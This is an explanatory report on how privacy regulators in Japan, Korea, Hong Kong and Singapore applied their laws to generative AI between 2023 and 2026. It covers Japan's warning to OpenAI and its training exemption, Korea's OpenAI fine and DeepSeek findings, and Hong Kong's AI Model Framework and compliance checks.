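# How Asia Pacific privacy authorities have applied their laws to generative AI

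## The privacy authorities and Japan's 2023 warning to OpenAI

The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities forum (APPA) brings together the regulators that enforce privacy law around the Pacific. It dates from 1992 and meets twice a year. Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities' *APPA 64 Communique* (2025) lists fifteen members that attended the November 2025 session in Macao: the national authorities of Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand (a new member); those of Hong Kong and Macao; and state or provincial bodies from New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria, British Columbia and California. Between 2023 and 2026, the authorities of Japan, Korea, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and Canada each had to work out how a privacy law older than ChatGPT applies to generative AI, software that produces text or images on request.

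A company's duties come from the law of each place where it does business, and the regulator there enforces them. APPA imposes no duties on companies. The forum adopts no common policy positions and issues no resolutions, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Regional Associations of Data Protection Authorities* (2022). Its members compare new laws and cases, and at the June 2026 session they discussed whether existing privacy rules can cope with AI agents, according to *Privacy Commissioner's Office Hosts the 65th Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (2026), a statement by Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD.

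Generative AI handles personal information, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, at three points. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it copied automatically from websites (web scraping), and this material includes people's names, illnesses and opinions. Users type personal information about themselves and others into their prompts. The model's output may contain true or false statements about real people.

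Regulators can respond to generative AI with guidance or enforcement. Guidance is a regulator's published view of how the law applies. It creates no new duty, but organisations must still comply with the law it explains. Enforcement is action against a named organisation, ranging from formal advice through findings and orders to fines.

### The warning of 1 June 2023

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, 個人情報保護委員会) warned two OpenAI companies, OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, on 1 June 2023. The next day it published a summary of the warning in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), a notice on the use of generative AI services.

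The statute behind the warning, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, generally lets a company collect and use ordinary personal information without consent if it specifies its purpose and tells people about it, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). But Article 20(2) forbids a business to acquire sensitive information without the person's prior consent, apart from listed exceptions such as a legal requirement, or a need to protect life, body or property when consent is hard to obtain. The Japanese category, "special care-required personal information", covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record, having been the victim of a crime, and other details that could expose a person to discrimination.

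This rule is hard to follow when scraping the web. In principle it applies even to information anyone can read online, such as a page on a support group's website that mentions someone's disability. *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI* (渡邉, 越田, 2026), a newsletter by lawyers at the Miyake firm, calls it physically impossible to get each person's consent across billions of web pages.

The PPC started from the consent rule all the same. It told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information about anyone, ChatGPT user or not, without prior consent unless an exception applied. For information that OpenAI collects for machine learning, it asked for four steps:

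1. Make the necessary efforts to keep sensitive information out of the material collected.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce as far as possible any sensitive information that the material may contain.
3. If sensitive information still turns up, delete it or make the people concerned unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before processing the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned, the PPC or a similar body asks OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, comply unless there is a legitimate reason to refuse.

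Article 20(2) prohibits acquiring the information, yet half of this list deals with information already acquired. In effect, the PPC accepted that OpenAI would acquire some of it anyway, and asked the company to clean the data before training. It made no requests about models OpenAI had already trained.

The PPC's request about prompts was narrower. If users had opted out of having their prompts used for machine learning, OpenAI was not to handle sensitive information in those prompts without a legitimate reason. The PPC also told OpenAI to notify people of the purposes for which it uses personal information, or publish those purposes, in Japanese. Article 21(1) already required any business that acquires personal information to notify people of its purposes or publish them. The PPC wanted the statement to reach non-users as well, which makes sense because scraping can collect information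 about people who have never used ChatGPT.

The PPC acted under Article 147, which covers guidance and advice, and did not issue a recommendation or order under Article 148. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai, in *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), used the Japanese legal term "administrative guidance". The term can be confusing because the PPC was taking enforcement action against a named company, though in its mildest form. The PPC had no power to impose a fine, and it did not find a breach. It described the concerns it had clearly recognised so far and reserved the right to act again if new ones appeared. By contrast, Korea's authority later fined OpenAI, and Canada's published full findings against the company.

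The warning does not mention false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers. The privacy authorities of the G7 countries did list generated content as a concern in a joint statement that year, along with training data and users' interactions. They also noted that existing law applied to generative AI.

### The alert to everyone else

Together with the summary, the PPC published an alert giving general guidance to businesses, public bodies and ordinary users. A business should enter personal information in a prompt only if this is necessary for the purpose it has specified for that information. It may break the law if it enters the information without the person's consent and the AI provider then handles it for anything other than producing the answer. The PPC therefore told businesses to check that the provider does not use such prompts for machine learning.

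A clinic might paste a patient's letter into a chatbot to get a summary. If the provider uses the letter only to write the summary, the clinic mainly has to check whether the task falls within its stated purpose. If the provider also trains a model on the letter, the clinic may have broken the law, even though another company does the training. The PPC did not name the provision, but it is probably Article 27(1), which forbids a business from giving personal information to a third party without consent.

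The PPC gave public bodies much the same advice, with the stricter condition that they use or provide only the minimum personal information their purpose requires. It warned individuals that a service may train on what they type, link it statistically with other information and later output it, accurately or not. It also warned that answers are based on probabilistic correlations, so fluent text can contain false personal information. It advised individuals to read the terms of use and the privacy policy before deciding for themselves what to enter.

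In August 2023 the PPC issued a flyer on the same subject, *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起(令和5年8月)* (2023). Its later work has affected AI developers more, because it led to a change in the consent rule on which the PPC based the warning.

### A consent exemption for AI training

The PPC began a periodic review of the Act in November 2023 and announced its plans on 9 January 2026 in its reform policy, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026). The Cabinet approved a bill on 7 April. According to Watanabe's guide to the new law, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (渡邉, 2026), the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the bill on 26 May, the upper house passed it on 10 July, and it was promulgated on 17 July. Some websites wrongly give April 2026 as the date of enactment, but the Diet had not yet passed the bill then.

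The amendment centres on a new concept, "statistical processing", which means extracting items from a large body of information and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing them to produce information about the tendencies or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual, and PPC rules must designate the activity as posing little risk to people's rights.

A business will be able to acquire sensitive information that is already public without consent, but only for this purpose. It must first publish its name and a description of the processing, keep the description accurate for as long as it holds the information, and process the information only as described.

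A business will also be able to give personal information to another organisation without consent if the recipient uses it only for statistical processing. Both parties must publish their names and the planned processing, and must state in a written agreement that the transfer relies on the exemption. The recipient cannot use the exemption to pass the information on, and a recipient abroad needs a compliance system that meets Japanese standards. These transfers are not limited to public information, and the government confirmed in the Diet that they could include unpublished medical histories with names attached.

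It is not entirely clear how much of generative AI fits the definition. The PPC's policy counts AI development as statistical processing if it can be classified as statistical processing, which is nearly circular. Watanabe and colleagues think pre-training, in which a language model learns general patterns from trillions of words and word fragments, probably qualifies because it is not meant to produce information about any particular person. They think further training may qualify if it adds general knowledge of a field, but probably not if it adapts the model to one person's tastes or history. Similarly, human feedback may qualify if it consists of anonymised ratings of answer quality, but may not if it is used to learn a particular person's preferences. Personal information in prompts, or in documents that a system looks up to answer a question, needs a separate legal basis.

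A developer in OpenAI's position could therefore lawfully do much of what the PPC warned against in 2023, if its pre-training qualifies and it publishes the required description. The four steps would still matter, because the exemption covers only information that a business needs to handle. Watanabe and colleagues read this limit as giving businesses no permission to seek out sensitive information. They expect filtering, prompt deletion and respect for requests not to collect to remain the working standard. Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) reports in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* that the government took a similar position in the Diet, saying it wants rules and guidelines to steer companies towards deleting or disguising sensitive details before sharing data or training on it.

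The amendment is stricter about clients' data. A contractor that processes personal information for a client will have a direct legal duty not to use it for anything beyond that work. Watanabe gives training a general-purpose model on a client's data as an example of a violation. Under the 2023 alert, the business writing the prompt had to check what the provider did with it. A provider that works as the client's contractor will now also be responsible for how it uses the prompt.

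### The dispute over the exemption

The PPC argues that if a person's record contributes only to a general result that no longer corresponds to anyone, the handling hardly affects that person's rights, and there is less reason to ask for consent. There is also a practical case, because the alternative of anonymising data before sharing it costs money and loses information, as Watanabe and colleagues point out, and developers have had to work without knowing whether ordinary web scraping was lawful. Supporters also want Japan to compete in AI, which Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) gives as the purpose of the exemption.

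Most of the opposition's anger concerned medical records. Critics asked why hospitals should be able to hand over patients' histories with names attached, and wanted names and addresses removed first. They also pointed out that an existing statute on medical data lets only certified operators handle such records, while the new exemption is open to any business. The government answered that a general duty to remove names would be a heavy burden because much hospital data is unstructured, and that requiring certification would defeat the aim of wider use. It conceded that handing over names is unlawful when they are plainly unnecessary and easy to remove. The health ministry added that the exemption does not automatically override doctors' duty of confidentiality.

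That limit is real, but it leaves a hospital and an AI company to decide between themselves what the company needs. An upper-house amendment to remove sensitive information from the exemption failed in committee on 8 July. Two days later, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai joined the ruling coalition in passing the bill, while the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against it, Jiji Press reported.

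An expert witness made the more technical objection that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does not anonymise the data. Someone may be able to extract personal information from the finished model, or find out whether a particular record was in its training data. The government replied that the risk is very low because statistical processing requires developers to generalise information until it no longer concerns individuals. This answer is weak because it describes what the law requires of the result, while the witness's objection was about what training does. The government also accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely lost a piece of personal information. It said that developers who took reasonable technical precautions would not automatically be in breach if some link to individuals survived. In an attached resolution, the upper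 house asked that safeguards take into account the risk of models identifying people or inferring sensitive details about them.

### The surcharge and the start date

In exchange for easier access to data, the amendment gives the PPC its first power to take money from companies. Until now, A&O Shearman notes, a company faced criminal penalties only if it went on breaking the law after a PPC order. The new administrative surcharge requires all of the following:

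- a violation of a listed kind, such as obtaining information by deception, giving it to a third party without consent, or going beyond the limits of the statistical exemption
- money or other benefit received for the violation, or for stopping it
- a failure to take reasonable care to prevent it
- significant harm to people's rights
- more than 1,000 people affected

One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026) gives examples from the PPC's briefing, including a company that receives personal information for statistical processing and sells it instead. The supplier is also at risk. The government told the Diet that a supplier who relies only on the recipient's word about its plans has not shown reasonable care.

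The surcharge equals what the company gained, so a company that escapes detection half the time would still profit on average, although repeat offenders pay more. Opposition members called the sums too low and the scope too narrow. Four Otsu city councillors, including Sugiura and Hayashi, called for the bill to be scrapped in a draft opinion, *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律案の廃案を求める意見書* (杉浦, 林, 2026), arguing that it followed the wishes of business groups. The surcharge applies only to serious cases with more than 1,000 victims, a limit Jiji Press also attributed to business concerns that a broader penalty would discourage legitimate use of data.

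Security failures, the usual cause of leaks, do not attract a surcharge. Acquiring sensitive information without consent, the conduct at the centre of the 2023 warning, does not attract one either, unless the company also used deception or committed another listed violation. The Communist Party's group raised both gaps in the upper house. The government defended the scope as a "small start" and promised to revisit it in reviews every three years. According to Watanabe, it also admitted that collecting a surcharge from a foreign company with no assets in Japan would be difficult.

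None of this is in force yet. Some criminal provisions start on 17 January 2027. The Cabinet will choose the start date for the exemption and the surcharge, which must fall within two years of promulgation. Watanabe puts that deadline at 16 July 2028, and A&O Shearman puts it a day later. Until then, Article 20(2) applies to AI developers as it did in June 2023. The surcharge will not apply to conduct from before it takes effect.

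The PPC's August 2026 outline, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), sets out what Cabinet orders and the PPC's own rules must still settle. According to Watanabe, the open questions include which kinds of AI development qualify as statistical processing, when information is no longer linked to an individual, and how much a hospital or company must delete before handing data over.

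## Korea's fine on OpenAI and its DeepSeek investigation

Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has the same English name as Japan's privacy regulator. It enforces the Personal Information Protection Act and, unlike the Japanese authority, could already fine companies in 2023. Eight weeks after Japan's warning, it fined OpenAI over a data leak. Its larger generative AI case, against the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, ended without a fine but changed how the service handled users' prompts.

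### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

ChatGPT showed some people's account details to other users from 5 p.m. on 20 March 2023 to 2 a.m. the next day, Korean time. The cause was a bug in open-source software that OpenAI used to cache data, or store it temporarily so that a service runs faster. The details were names, email and billing addresses, the last four digits of credit cards and the cards' expiry dates, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The leak affected users of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, including 687 in Korea.

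The PIPC opened an investigation on its own initiative that month, and on 27 July it announced a fine of 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for OpenAI's failure to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The PIPC did not penalise the company for the leak itself because, after technical experts reviewed the bug, it concluded that OpenAI had not neglected generally expected protective measures. In September 2023, revised rules extended the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

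The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* reported that the PIPC fined Meta 7.4 billion won on the same day it fined OpenAI. Meta's fine, about 2,000 times as large as OpenAI's, was for collecting personal information without consent and using it for targeted advertising.

The PIPC recommended that OpenAI inspect its systems, prevent a repeat of the leak, comply with Korean law and cooperate with future inspections. It had also found several faults unrelated to the bug. ChatGPT's privacy policy was only in English and was unclear about contractors, the destruction of personal information and who represented OpenAI in Korea. OpenAI did not ask users for separate consent when they registered. It barred children under 13, but Korean law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. OpenAI answered that it was new to running a global service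 and told the PIPC how it would comply. The PIPC did not fine OpenAI for any of these faults, and it later found several of them at DeepSeek.

### Inspections of AI services in 2024

The PIPC next used preliminary inspections, which check a service for privacy risks before they cause serious harm. These inspections usually end in recommendations. The first ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to the legal publisher Chambers. It covered OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024). The PIPC found deficiencies in how the companies processed personal information and recommended improvements to all six on 27 March 2024. One concern, covered in Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?*, was whether companies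 told users that employees might read their conversations.

In guidelines from that month, AI companies were asked to delete pages that expose details such as resident registration numbers, phone numbers or bank accounts, and to explain clearly how they process users' information in training. Like Japan's requests to OpenAI, these measures allow scraping to continue and are meant to remove personal details from the data it collects.

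In June 2024 the PIPC recommended improvements to four companies with AI applications: SK Telecom, Naver's subsidiary Snow, DeepL and VUNO. SK Telecom's service summarised phone calls and interpreted them in real time, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators*.

### DeepSeek's launch and suspension

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January the PIPC wrote to DeepSeek's headquarters in China to ask who was responsible for personal information, what the company collected and why, how it used and stored the information, and whether it shared any. The PIPC also began its own technical analysis of the data the service transmitted. Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters* reported that a week later the PIPC still did not call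 this a formal investigation and said it could not yet specify any measures.

DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its domestic agent on 10 February. It acknowledged that it had given too little thought to Korean law when it launched worldwide and offered to cooperate. The PIPC expected the necessary changes to take considerable time and recommended suspending the service first. DeepSeek accepted, and new downloads from Korean app stores stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

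The PIPC later called the suspension voluntary. This was legally accurate because it had issued no order, but the PIPC had suggested the suspension. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. Nam Seok, who headed the investigation, said blocking existing users was difficult and DeepSeek had no suitable way to do it, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed*. The PIPC could only ask existing users not to type personal information into their prompts.

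The measure also did not apply to DeepSeek's openly published models, which other companies can run themselves. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said the use of such models was "something to be encouraged" as long as the authorities watched for security problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*.

### The findings of 24 April

The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' personal information to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. Korean law generally requires detailed notice and consent for transfers abroad, or equivalent safeguards, as IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* explains. Nam said ChatGPT and other services also send information abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without telling users or getting their permission.

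Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* reported the PIPC's estimate that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. The service had about 50,000 daily users for a month, so the estimate appears to be daily users multiplied by 30 days. If so, it counts regular users many times, and the number of different people was probably much lower.

The most contentious transfers went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Volcano received the full text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud to fix security vulnerabilities and improve the user interface. It also said that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and would not use the information for marketing.

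The PIPC answered that none of these purposes required sending the prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia and Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives the date as 10 March. If the April date is right, prompts from existing users probably kept reaching Volcano for almost eight weeks after the suspension.

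DeepSeek also trained its AI on users' prompts. The PIPC noted that other AI companies do the same, but DeepSeek gave users no way to refuse and did not sufficiently explain the practice in its terms or privacy policy. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March, after the PIPC raised the problem.

The remaining faults were simpler to correct. The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and it omitted the procedures for destroying personal information, the safety measures and the contact details of the person responsible. DeepSeek submitted a revised policy on 28 March. The original policy also said that the service collected users' typing patterns and rhythms. DeepSeek removed that passage, saying it had never collected this data and had written the passage before deciding what the service would collect. The company also claimed not to collect information from children under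 14, but it did not check users' ages at registration. It introduced an age check during the inspection.

### The force of a corrective recommendation

The PIPC issues "corrective recommendations" for clear violations of the law and "improvement recommendations" where a violation is unclear but a change is needed. DeepSeek received three of the first kind:

- establish a legal basis for transferring personal information abroad
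- immediately destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano
- publish the privacy policy in Korean

In its improvement recommendations, the PIPC asked DeepSeek to follow the stricter safeguards it had recommended to other AI companies in 2024, find and destroy any information collected from children, strengthen security in all its systems and appoint a domestic representative. The request about training was also in this category, which is for unclear violations, and the PIPC did not declare it unlawful to train on prompts without an opt-out. DeepSeek had already added the opt-out the PIPC asked for.

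A corrective recommendation is not binding when the PIPC issues it, but if the company accepts it within ten days, the law treats the company as having received an enforceable corrective order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done about both sets of recommendations, and the PIPC planned at least two checks. If DeepSeek had refused, the PIPC might have opened a formal investigation or taken other measures, according to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025). The process works much like a settlement, because the regulator quickly gets an enforceable commitment and the company avoids a longer case that might end in a fine.

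DeepSeek formally accepted the PIPC's demands within days (Lee, 2025, *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*). Its app returned to the stores on 28 April. The new privacy policy had a section for Korea that named the four foreign recipients and told users that they could refuse the transfers. But a PIPC official said that day that the commission had not yet verified one of its three main demands, the destruction of the prompts at Volcano, because it first needed the relevant documents (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

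Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, with a finding on the voluntary suspension and the corrections. The commission issued this finding during the final round of a competition for good administrative work. Because such competitions reward success stories, the finding is weaker evidence of compliance than a published inspection report would be.

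In 2026 the PIPC followed up on companies whose privacy policies it had rated as inadequate the year before, and found that some problems remained. DeepSeek was answering Korean users' privacy questions in Chinese, and Wrtn did not answer at all. People who phoned OpenAI's domestic agent were told to send an email, but got no reply. NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신* (2026) reports that on 9 September the PIPC recommended improvements to all three, and to Tesla Korea and Nike. DeepSeek had fixed its documents and settings within weeks in 2025, but more than a year later Korean users could still struggle to exercise the rights those documents described.

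### What the case achieved

Italy's regulator banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' information on 30 January 2025, after the company claimed that EU law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force a year later, whereas in Korea DeepSeek complied and resumed service within ten weeks of the suspension. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, attribute the difference to the regulators' leverage, mechanisms for holding the company accountable and market incentives. In their view, the PIPC's record of tough enforcement made the threat of consequences credible. They add that DeepSeek may have chosen to deal with the more convenient regulators, or may have been too small to deal with them all at once.

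With only two countries to compare, it is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. The PIPC also asked for changes DeepSeek could make quickly: an opt-out, a translated and more complete policy, an age check and an end to one data flow. It did not ask DeepSeek to retrain or withdraw a model.

The OpenAI fine was for reporting a leak late. The DeepSeek findings covered where users' input went and whether users could keep it out of training. Neither case decided whether a company may train a model on scraped personal information.

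The PIPC has imposed tougher remedies when a company obtained the information unlawfully. In January 2025 it found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent 40 million users' information to Alipay, which used it to build customer scores for Apple's payment service without notice or consent. It imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered Alipay to erase the algorithm, according to IAPP. A 2021 case against the chatbot company Scatter Lab had already confirmed that the Act covers AI training data. Neither case involved scraping the public web, but the Alipay order shows that the PIPC is prepared to demand the deletion of a model, a much harsher remedy than anything it asked of DeepSeek.

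### Guidance on the legal basis for training

The PIPC has addressed scraping in guidance instead. Its guidelines on generative AI of 6 August 2025 cover four stages, according to the law firm Shin & Kim: setting objectives, choosing a strategy, training and developing the system, and deploying and managing it. A company must begin with a specific, clear and lawful purpose, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*. GRC Report's *South Korea’s Privacy Regulator Steps In to Bring Order* explains that the guidelines also distinguish between using another company's model as an online service, adapting a ready-made model and developing one from scratch.

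The PIPC points developers who use publicly available personal information to the "legitimate interest" clause in Article 15 of the Act. The clause allows processing without consent if the developer's purpose is legitimate, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the developer's interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Safeguards such as filtering out identification numbers help meet the last condition. The PIPC accepts that training on public data can be lawful, but each developer has to make and defend its own assessment. Because this is guidance, a court or the PIPC could later find that a particular developer got the balance wrong.

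Training AI on information that a company already holds about its customers is often secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one for which the company collected it. The company normally needs new consent or another legal basis, or must first anonymise the information or replace identifying details with pseudonyms. Companies complained that these alternatives made it hard to develop some AI systems. Temporary exemptions let selected projects use video or voice recordings containing personal information, for example to detect phone scams or develop self-driving robots.

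### The 2026 amendment

The National Assembly replaced this case-by-case arrangement with a permanent rule on 20 August 2026. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), companies will be able to use lawfully collected personal information to develop AI beyond the existing legal grounds. The PIPC says this will apply where anonymised or pseudonymised data would make development difficult or substantially limit it, or where using the information is necessary for AI development in the public interest. Its English release joins the two situations with "or", but the headline describes the whole scheme as serving the public interest. The number of commercial projects that qualify will depend on how strictly the PIPC reads the public-interest condition.

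The company must take extra safeguards and disclose the use in its privacy policy. The PIPC must also review the project. For sensitive information, or numbers that uniquely identify a person, the company must also assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. Japan's exemption for statistical processing, by contrast, lets companies proceed once they publish a description and meet the other conditions.

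The PIPC plans a quicker review for technology that is the same as or similar to what it has already examined. But technically similar systems can use very different information about very different people, so the PIPC may learn little about a new project's risks from an earlier approval.

The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027. On 23 November 2026 the PIPC published a draft decree with the details. It would require companies to name a person in charge and destroy the information once they no longer need it, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026). Developers of technology with a high privacy risk would also have to assess it beforehand and strictly control access to the information, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려* (2026).

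The law will probably do little to help developers who scrape the web, since the PIPC presents it as a solution for information that companies collected with consent or to perform a contract. These developers will still have to rely mainly on legitimate interest.

### When a business enters its customers' information

In March 2026 the PIPC found the privacy policies of generative AI services inadequate and met with eleven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Naver, to discuss how to explain their use of prompts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*. That year it advised services to state whether they train on users' input and how users can refuse.

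This does not help people whose information someone else enters. If a company pastes job applications or customer complaints into a chatbot, the company controls the training setting, and the applicants and customers may not know it exists. Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, examined the problem in a report for the Korea Internet & Security Agency, covered in iNews24's *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지* (2026). Cho makes much the same distinction under Korean law as Japan's 2023 alert did. If the AI provider goes beyond the task and trains its own model on the complaints, the company may need the customers' consent or another legal basis. Without either, both businesses could be liable. Cho advises companies to rule out such training in their contracts with AI providers.

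## Hong Kong's and Singapore's guidance for organisations that use AI

A company that enters customers' information into someone else's AI system has to decide whether the provider may train on it, which records the system may use, who checks the answers and what to tell customers. Hong Kong's regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), published a guide to the whole process on 11 June 2024.

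The PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (2024) covers any AI that uses personal information, including generative AI, but it is only for organisations that buy AI from others and then customise or operate it. The PCPD refers organisations that build their own models to its 2021 ethical guidance.

The Model Framework is a recommendation, but parts of it restate binding rules in the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. A company is not legally required to set up the AI committee the PCPD recommends, but the Ordinance requires it to get customers' consent before using their records for an unrelated new purpose.

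### A chatbot under the Model Framework

The PCPD's recommendations fall into four areas. A Hong Kong retailer that buys a customer-service chatbot and adapts it with its own customer records would have work to do in each.

**Strategy and governance.** The retailer first decides what the chatbot is for and which uses of AI it will not allow. The PCPD recommends that a senior executive lead a committee that reports to the board and includes members from departments such as legal, security and customer service. The retailer also checks the supplier's competence and trains its own staff.

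The contract should state each party's legal role. The retailer chooses the records, so it is probably the "data user", the party that controls the information. A supplier that only provides the platform is probably a "data processor". The retailer must then use the contract or other means to make the supplier keep the information secure and delete it when it is no longer needed.

**Risk assessment and human oversight.** Under the guidance, a team from several departments assesses the risks before the organisation buys a chatbot and again after any significant update. This work includes a privacy impact assessment, which is a written study of a project's privacy risks and how to reduce them. The team considers how much information the chatbot uses, how sensitive it is, whether it could leak through the chatbot's answers, and how likely and severe the harm would be.

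The risk depends on what the company does with the AI. The PCPD considers an internal translation tool less likely to affect people significantly than a chatbot that replies directly to customers. The level of risk then determines how closely people should supervise the system:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people keep control of the decisions. This is for high-risk uses, such as assessing job applicants or creditworthiness.
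- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system and step in when necessary. This is for risks that are not negligible, or where closer control is impractical or too expensive.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts without human intervention. This is for minimal or low risks.

The PCPD does not assign customer-service chatbots to a single one of these levels, and the retailer might need all three. The chatbot could give opening hours without supervision. If it looks up orders and discusses payments, employees should probably monitor it and be ready to take over. If it helps decide who may buy on credit, an employee should make the decision. The PCPD warns that people tend to rely too much on AI output, so reviewers need the knowledge and authority to overrule it.

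**Customising and managing the system.** The retailer's customers gave their details to buy things, so using those details to adapt a chatbot may be a secondary use. If the new purpose is unrelated to the original one, the Ordinance requires the customers' express and voluntary consent. The retailer can avoid this requirement by anonymising the records, because anonymised information is no longer personal information.

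Even where a retailer may use customer records, it should use only what it needs. In the PCPD's example, a fashion retailer that wants a chatbot to recommend clothes may need past purchases and browsing histories to fine-tune it (train an existing model further), but not customers' names or contact details. If the chatbot instead looks up records when a customer asks a question, the PCPD recommends that, after answering, the system discard any personal information it loaded.

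Before launch, the retailer tests the chatbot with unusual and malicious prompts and with data it held back from the customisation. If a model has adapted too closely to particular records, attackers can generally extract the information in them more easily. After launch, the retailer monitors the chatbot and keeps an incident plan that names who can switch it off.

**Communication.** The retailer must tell customers what it uses their information for, including any AI training, and what kinds of organisation may receive it, such as the AI supplier. The PCPD also recommends telling people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Customers have a legal right to see and correct their information. If the chatbot's answers could affect them significantly, the retailer should, where possible, let them ask for an explanation or a human, and should consider letting them opt out of the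 AI.

The Model Framework is less helpful on how the supplier trained the underlying model. The PCPD asks buyers to consider the source, legality and quality of the training data, but a retailer buying a finished product has little way to check them.

### What the PCPD found in its compliance checks

The PCPD checked 28 organisations between August 2023 and February 2024, before it published the Model Framework, according to the PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations*. A second round, from February to May 2025, covered 60 organisations. Of these, 48 used AI, and half of those used it to handle personal information. The PCPD found no breach of privacy law, Ng reported in *Half of Hong Kong organisations audited by watchdog collect personal data*.

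The third round began in January 2026 and also covered 60 organisations. This time 57 used AI, and again 24 handled personal information through it. The PCPD again found no breach, according to the PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). The 24 organisations varied more in how far they followed the recommended practices:

| Practice | Organisations, out of 24 |
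|---|---|
| Tested AI systems before using them | 23 |
| Carried out privacy impact assessments | 19 |
| Used human-in-the-loop oversight | 19 |
| Had rules for employees' use of generative AI | 17 |
| Consulted the PCPD's AI guidance | 15 |
| Audited their use of AI regularly | 15 |
| Covered AI incidents in their data breach plans | 9 |
| Mentioned AI tools in the statements they give people when collecting information | 7 |

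All 24 organisations gave people the statement that the law requires, which included the purposes of collection and the possible recipients. But 17 did not mention AI in the statement, so their customers may not have known that an AI system would process their information.

Every organisation that consulted the Model Framework used human-in-the-loop oversight. The PCPD welcomed this, although the framework reserves this level of oversight for high-risk systems. Either these organisations were more cautious than the PCPD asks, or some of them used the term for weaker forms of oversight. The results give only a rough idea of trends, because the PCPD added sectors in 2026, including accounting and logistics. Half of the organisations had more than 500 employees, so the results are less informative about small businesses.

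All 24 organisations let employees use generative AI at work. Seven had no rules for this, and five of those planned to introduce them. The PCPD has published a checklist to help employers write such rules. The Model Framework advises employers to specify what employees may enter in prompts. For example, it says that a law firm adapting a chatbot to draft documents should caution employees against entering clients' personal or confidential information.

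In 2026 the PCPD extended this advice to AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It told organisations to give an agent only the access it needs for its task, install it from official sources and be careful with plugins. The PCPD reported that Hong Kong's commissioner and Denise Wong, the head of Singapore's privacy regulator, led the discussion of agents at the APPA forum in June.

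### Singapore's 2024 guidelines on other kinds of AI

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued advisory guidelines on 1 March 2024 for AI that makes recommendations or decisions. Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data* (2024) notes that the guidelines do not deal with generative AI. However, they explain exceptions to consent that also apply to generative AI.

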